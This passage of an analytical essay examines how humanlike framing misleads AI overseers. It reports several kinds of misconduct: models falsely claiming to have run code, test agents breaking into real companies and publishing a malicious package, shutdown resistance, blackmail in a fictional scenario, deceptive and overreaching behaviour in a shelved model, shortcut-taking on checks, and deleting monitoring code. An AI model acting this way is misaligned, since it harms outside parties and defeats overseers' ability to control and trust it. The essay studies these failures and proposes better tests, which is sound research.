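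o3 said it had run a quick check on a laptop, which was bound to be false. Few people would question the same statement from a colleague, and it would be useful information. A human template makes this divergent case harder to notice because nothing in the wording is strange, so the listener has to remember that o3 has no laptop.

Someone applying the template would also infer that o3 was lying, since a person who made this claim and then elaborated on it would be. Chowdhury and colleagues considered other possibilities, including that o3 did not keep its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. If a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, it had no record to consult and may have produced the kind of explanation that a programmer would give. That would make it another failure caused by missing text. They offered this as a hypothesis, and it is incomplete because it does not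 explain why the model first claimed to have run code.

Unlike the earlier cases, this one was discovered before release, when outside testers asked the model how it had done its work. It is therefore more an example of how an overseer could be misled than of reviewers actually being misled.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is an older example. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a journalist spent two hours in February 2023 trying to return it to ordinary searches while it declared its love for him and insisted that he did not love his wife. When another journalist questioned its earlier mistakes, it became hostile and made false accusations against him.

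The content of each outburst is recognizably human, and readers could easily take them for the feelings of a character hidden behind the search engine. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of a session. That treats length as the trigger, which is not how we would usually explain a person's infatuation or resentment. Reviewers who had tried the chatbot mainly in short exchanges would not have tested for the problem. But a limit can work without anyone understanding the cause, and under the persona selection model, a long and increasingly dramatic conversation might well shift the chatbot toward a more dramatic character. If so, a reader who knew how such scenes go in fiction could have predicted roughly what it would say, though perhaps not when.

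### Test runs that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of these runs, Claude gained access to the systems of a total of three real organizations.

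In each run, Claude played a game that required it to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test. Nobody at either company noticed for about three months. Two of the three organizations told Anthropic that they had not noticed either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

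The most unusual run involved Claude Mythos 5. It found a document with instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist, and it decided to publish a malicious package under that name. This required an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude needed an email address to register, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found an email provider that did not require one. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

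Early in the run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was not real, because it did not recognize the organizations vouching for the security of its connections and the date on the systems was in 2026. Both the organizations and the date were genuine. When automatic scanners began to install the package, Claude assumed they were part of the game.

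People do not normally treat the current year as evidence that their surroundings are fake, but a model might, perhaps because its training text ends earlier. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had gone to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test. This is the clearest published example of a capable system doing something that a person who usually behaved the same way would not do.

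It is also one of the few cases with a count. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that is a minimum. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

Anthropic's overseers made two of the four mistakes. They did not test whether the environment was sealed, and they did not notice when Claude left it. Human expectations may have contributed to the first mistake. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text, and a human player would hardly need to be told that real companies were off limits. Anthropic now thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated what was in scope. But failing to check a network connection is a common engineering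 mistake, and the overseers did not notice Claude leaving because nobody was reading the transcripts.

The cause can also be misread. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and carried on. A human hacker who did that would be committing a crime. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models had a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That is plausible for a system that had been told it was in a game, but a developer has an interest in the milder explanation. METR, an independent evaluation organization, was discussing a review in which it would have access to all the transcripts.

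The Axios article *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5 mistook the real world for a test, but overseers more often worry that a model will recognize a real test and behave better than it otherwise would. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

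If suspecting a test changes how a model behaves, most test results are evidence only of how it behaves when suspicious. Suppose a model shows no failures in 1,000 tests, but it suspected a test in 960 of them and would not do so in ordinary use. Only the other 40 tests are then evidence about ordinary use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the failure rate there, instead of 0.3%.

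That is the worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is or acting differently. The 96% figure also comes from one version of one model in one set of tests.

People also behave well for inspectors, and driving examiners and restaurant inspectors have always had to allow for this. They usually make the test resemble normal conditions. This is harder with AI systems, because a clue as odd as the year may reveal that they are being tested.

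### A release that OpenAI stopped

Some reviews do catch serious problems. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model able to do more complex work with less human help, in October 2026. In late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes press reports that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

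In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a release. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat behavioral problems as reasons to block one. By September 2026, it was describing an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, had to pass before even employees could use it.

The public accounts of this review show none of the four misreadings. The faults testers found were deception, disobedience and overreach, which all have human names and which they already knew to look for. That fits Marks and colleagues' expectation that dangerous behavior will come from recognizable traits, and it is a point in favor of human templates. But it is weak evidence that familiar faults are the main ones, because reviewers can stop a release only over faults they find. If GPT-6.1 Astra had also had a fault like Claude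 Code's, which appeared only after an hour's pause, the same tests could easily have missed it.

### What collections of incidents can add

Individual cases are weak evidence of how common a kind of failure is. Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents, dated 2016 to 2026, from two public databases. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, allowing more than one kind per incident, and by how much the system did between points at which a person was involved.

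In 152 incidents, about 22% of the total, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. Of these, 114 involved low-autonomy systems, where a person took part at each step, and 38 involved high-autonomy systems. Among the 114, the error was "most often" in finished output that looked correct, though Wang and colleagues do not count these cases.

The main example is a report that the consulting firm Deloitte prepared for an Australian government department for A$440,000. It contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found these errors after publication. In an example with high autonomy, the coding agent Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went into use with this flaw.

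These examples support the idea that errors escape notice when they look ordinary, but they don't show that the errors were non-human. Programmers often reverse conditions by accident, and dishonest authors have long invented references. The classification records whether people could see, stop and undo a failure, but not whether a person would have made the same mistake, so it can't be used to calculate the share of divergent cases among the 152. The case in which the agent deleted more than 200 messages from Yue's inbox is under another heading because Yue noticed the problem but could not stop it.

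A database can contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported. To check their sources, Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many incidents both databases miss, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The second database holds 6 of the first one's 20 incidents, or 30%. If it holds the same share of all such incidents, its 16 would imply a total of about 53. The two databases together hold 30, so about 23 would be in neither.

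This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it assumes that the two databases collect incidents independently. Both rely on the press and tend to include the same famous stories, so the real number missing is probably higher. The estimate also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, which matter most for a claim about what overseers miss.

The company accounts suggest what helps a failure to surface:

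| Fault | Time before the developer acted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 3 days | Early use and user feedback |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 days | User complaints |
| Misrouted requests to Claude | 30 days | User complaints |
| Break-ins during Claude's tests | About 7 months for the earliest | A search that began after another company's disclosure |

Users found the first three because the faults made their work or conversations worse. No user was reading the test transcripts, and those incidents might still be unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. Likewise, no customer would complain about a fault in an AI system's safety research, like the revealing file name that Bowkis and colleagues imagine.

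Even a complete list of AI failures would not show that humanlike behavior makes faults harder to catch. That would require knowing how long similar faults go unnoticed in systems that don't seem human. Technology companies also publish postmortems of database and payment system failures, and many of these describe narrow tests and misleading averages too. A researcher could match these faults with AI faults by frequency and number of users affected, then compare how long they took to discover.

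## Re-examined studies that read human motives into AI behavior

People can notice an odd behavior and still disagree about its cause. When Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a real company, for example, it may have disregarded the harm or trusted the instructions that called everything a simulation. An overseer who asks why a person would act this way may settle on a motive that the system does not have. Similar disputes have arisen over laboratory studies, which researchers can repeat under changed conditions to test the competing explanations.

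### The shutdown studies

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive study of whether AI models resist being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, interfered with the shutdown and continued to further problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

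The models in the Palisade study may have resisted shutdown because the researchers had told them to solve the problems and a shutdown would prevent that. The resistance can look like a wish to live, because we would assume that motive in a person who fought off an attempt to kill them. One of the Palisade researchers has since said that the team never attributed the behavior to a general wish to survive.

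Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the two explanations in 2025. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of these conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that a shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
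| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished, without the clearer instruction | 100% |

This measure was strict, since a model that tried to save its answers before shutting down counted as not complying. In the last three conditions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

The change in timing distinguishes the explanations most clearly, because a survival motive would still give the model a reason to resist after the task is done, but a motive to finish the task would not.

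These results leave some room for a survival motive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the most resistant of the original models. According to Thorstad, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced Grok 4's resistance only to 72%, and 2% still remained when that instruction had priority over "literally any other instruction". The models that complied fully could also have had a wish to survive that was weaker than their tendency to follow clear instructions. In a third of the original runs where Gemini did not comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. If Gemini believed this, those runs do not show what it would do if its existence were at stake.

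The mathematics problems are therefore poor evidence that any model has a survival drive, or that none does. Thorstad adds that resistance did no serious harm in this single task, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model would resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

Human motives still come up in newer work. Fortune (2026) quotes University of California researchers who found that models sometimes acted to keep other models running and suggested that this might be "something resembling AI solidarity". *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) more cautiously describes a model's choice to keep running as "self-preservation-like" within the test, and adds that this does not demonstrate a motive or intention.

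### How firm the measurements are

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of humanlike misbehavior need stronger evidence for what they claim. They propose three levels of evidence:

- Behavioral evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular test, as scored by a particular judge.
- Functional evidence shows that the behavior reliably causes harm in realistic conditions.
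- Causal evidence shows why the model does it, which requires changing the suspected cause and testing other explanations.

The Palisade study's resistance rates are behavioral evidence. "The model wants to survive" is a causal claim, and those rates cannot support it alone.

Even the rates can be unstable. Gupta and colleagues examined research on emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful attitudes after narrow training, as in the insecure-code experiment. Researchers usually have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and count low scores as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers using different judges and rules:

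| Judge | Scores on the boundary | Answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Excluded | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Included | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | Excluded | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Included | 12.9% |

The boundary matters so much because the judge often gives exactly 30, the cutoff score. Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, removed this problem and gave 5.88% for GPT-4o mini. The judge's instructions could also influence the results, since they began with a statement that the model might be harmful and ended with a request not to miss any harmful cases.

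These answers came from a small open model that Gupta and colleagues had trained on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. They counted 54 of its 918 coherent answers as misaligned, which is the 5.88%. Training on ordinary, correct answers that mentioned excrement led to 47 misaligned answers out of 1,039, or 4.52%. Another study had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

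A researcher who saw only the result for bad code might conclude that the training had taught the model malice. The results for harmless data suggest that any unusual training may slightly weaken a model's good behavior. But the rates come from different studies, and it would help to know the small model's rate before training. The earlier finding that the effect disappears when users explicitly ask for insecure code also still supports the malicious-character explanation.

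Some tests can classify an honest model as deceptive. DeceptionBench contains 150 scenarios, each with six versions of the prompt. In one scenario, a client with a certificate for a $50,000 donation asks a junior associate to present it to the tax authority. The judge has information that the client never made the donation, but the prompt omits this. A model that presents the certificate in good faith therefore fails. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 scenarios (18%) had at least one version that lacked the necessary facts. The share of individual prompts affected is between 3%, if each of those scenarios has one faulty version, and 18%, if all six are faulty.

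Looking inside the model does not necessarily solve this problem. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Both raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of honest examples in which the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", or reciting an actor's line. Marks and colleagues hope that auditors can build detectors for familiar traits. However, these two probes seem to have learned what deceptive situations look like rather than how to recognize an intention to deceive, though other probes may do better.

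### Lessons from research on ape language

Researchers have made similar mistakes with animals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, who had also hoped to talk with apes, recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they wanted. Nim may have learned only that making many signs brought food sooner.

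Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. Fewer people mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

They also criticize studies that lack control conditions. In one study of chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which is good evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent, and a move can be unexpected just because it is bad.

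Their most useful suggestion is to test the same conflict with a harmless subject. Suppose a developer instructs a model to recommend one dessert, and the model then learns that another is better. If it wavers between them, nobody will see a threat to humanity, even though the conflict resembles one between finishing a task and shutting down. If researchers ran both versions and models disobeyed equally often in each, there would be no need to assume that shutdown had special significance for the models.

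The comparison with apes is a warning about methods and cannot show that AI systems do not scheme. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the comparison fails in one respect, because AI abilities are growing quickly. Some later evidence also did not depend on a scenario written to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, were not designed to see whether Claude would break into real companies.

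Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, extend the criticism to language model research as a whole. To measure humanlike wording, they hid words such as "model" in research abstracts and had a language model judge whether "he" or "she" fit the gap better than "it". In a large archive of language-technology papers, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022. The method measures only wording, and a researcher can write that a model "knows" something without meaning it literally.

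Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind such wording, such as the ideas that training and testing methods designed for people are best for models and that humanlike behavior reflects humanlike intentions. For example, if we think of a flattering model as a servile person, we may try to fix it by telling it to be more assertive. But OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery largely to changes in its training rewards, which such instructions would not have changed. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to consider other approaches alongside human comparisons, which they credit with advances such as having models reason step by step.

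### Whether the motive matters

A model that blocks its own shutdown is dangerous whatever its reason. Self-preservation helps an agent achieve many different goals (the instrumental convergence argument), so a strong drive to finish tasks could lead a model to resist shutdown just as a wish to live could. Thorstad replies that an agent may also have goals that weigh against resistance, such as respecting people's preferences. That is true, but safety then depends on how the agent weighs its goals, which overseers would still need to find out.

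Gupta and colleagues accept that developers and regulators sometimes have to act before anyone knows the cause. They think behavioral evidence is enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They object to presenting uncertain evidence as settled, because repeated exaggeration would make real warnings less credible.

The right remedy depends on the motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the software faster, a simple filter that holds destructive actions for approval should be enough. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it would try to get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

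Words for motives can be useful without being literally true of the system. Marks and colleagues defend them as a way to predict how the assistant character will behave. Summerfield and colleagues object that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be nothing like one offstage. But an AI assistant plays much the same role in nearly every conversation, so users have reason to care what that role is like. An attributed motive should be judged by whether it predicts behavior in new situations better than the alternatives do.

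### Mistaking a strange failure for a missing ability

Overseers can also go wrong by holding AI too strictly to human standards. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance (how well a system does on a test) from competence (what it can do under ideal conditions). We readily accept that a nervous student may know more than an exam shows, but when a language model fails at something easy, we are more likely to conclude that it lacks the ability.

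Their examples show how a test can hide an ability. Researchers can test a model's grasp of grammar by asking whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The probabilities often show a better grasp, because answering the question also requires an explicit judgment about grammar. In another case, people seemed better than models at following deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Models did as well as people or better once another researcher gave them a few examples.

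A second form of the bias is discounting a system's success because its method is unlike a human's. The method should instead be judged by how widely it works. A model that uses an unfamiliar but general method of addition can add, while one that has memorized a table of sums can't handle sums outside the table.

This bias could be harmful in safety testing. While a user who stops trusting a harmless chatbot after a strange error loses a useful tool, a tester who concludes from such an error that a model lacks a dangerous ability may approve a system that has it. Still, if every failure might be due to the test, no failure could show that an ability is missing. Testers can check by changing the suspected obstacle, for example by giving the model examples or more time to reason, and seeing whether it then succeeds. Whatever the cause, people who need correct answers now have to plan for failures.

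### Telling a motive from a mistake

Changing the conditions can also help identify motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realize it was causing harm. It lists ten cases in which a closer look suggested a benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers planted false, defamatory claims about Anthropic in the real ones. A person who did this would look like a loyal employee covering up bad news. Claude apparently took the planted text for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore.

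In another case, researchers removed an instruction telling Claude Opus 4.1 to think about its ability to continue pursuing its goals, and its rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario fell from 86% to 18%. The instruction clearly contributed to the blackmail, but 18% is still a high rate. The post uses its ten cases to illustrate a point, so we can't estimate from them how often suspicious behavior turns out to be innocent.

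The UK AI Security Institute found more support for bad motives. It varied the situations in which models had misbehaved and found that strategic factors influenced their behavior about as much as changes to their instructions did. It concluded that earlier incidents were "in part" genuine misalignment. An overseer should therefore not assume by default that a misbehaving model was confused.

Tests sometimes support a human-sounding motive. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some software, but existing errors in the code stopped it from saving its work. In 13% of runs, it went against its instructions by taking a shortcut instead of fixing them all. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It also never advised leaving the errors alone when asked about someone else's case, which suggests it didn't think it was supposed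 to leave them. "Laziness" was therefore a good description, although a model that was bad at long repairs might also take more shortcuts when there were more errors. Kimi did not try to hide its shortcuts when it could choose how closely a reviewer would look.

*Model Incrimination* studies six situations of this kind and likewise starts by generating hypotheses. Gerson and Aditya warn that such situations can be contrived in many ways, which makes the results harder to interpret.

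An overseer could investigate the deletions from Summer Yue's inbox in the same way. The agent deleted mail without approval either because it no longer had the instruction to wait or because it disregarded that instruction. The overseer could restart the agent from just before the first deletion, with a copy of the inbox, and put the instruction back into the shortened record. The deletions should stop if the instruction had been missing, and continue if the agent had been disregarding it. As a control, the overseer could instead add an unrelated sentence of the same length, to check whether any change to the record would stop the deletions.

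Restarting from that point also makes a rare failure practical to study. Without it, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 sessions with no failures. Suppose the agent deletes mail in 10% of restarts from the saved point. If restoring the instruction made no difference, the chance of seeing no deletions in 29 restarts with the instruction restored would be 0.9^29, or about 5%. The overseer can run this test only if the software saved both the shortened record and the state of the inbox before the deletions began.
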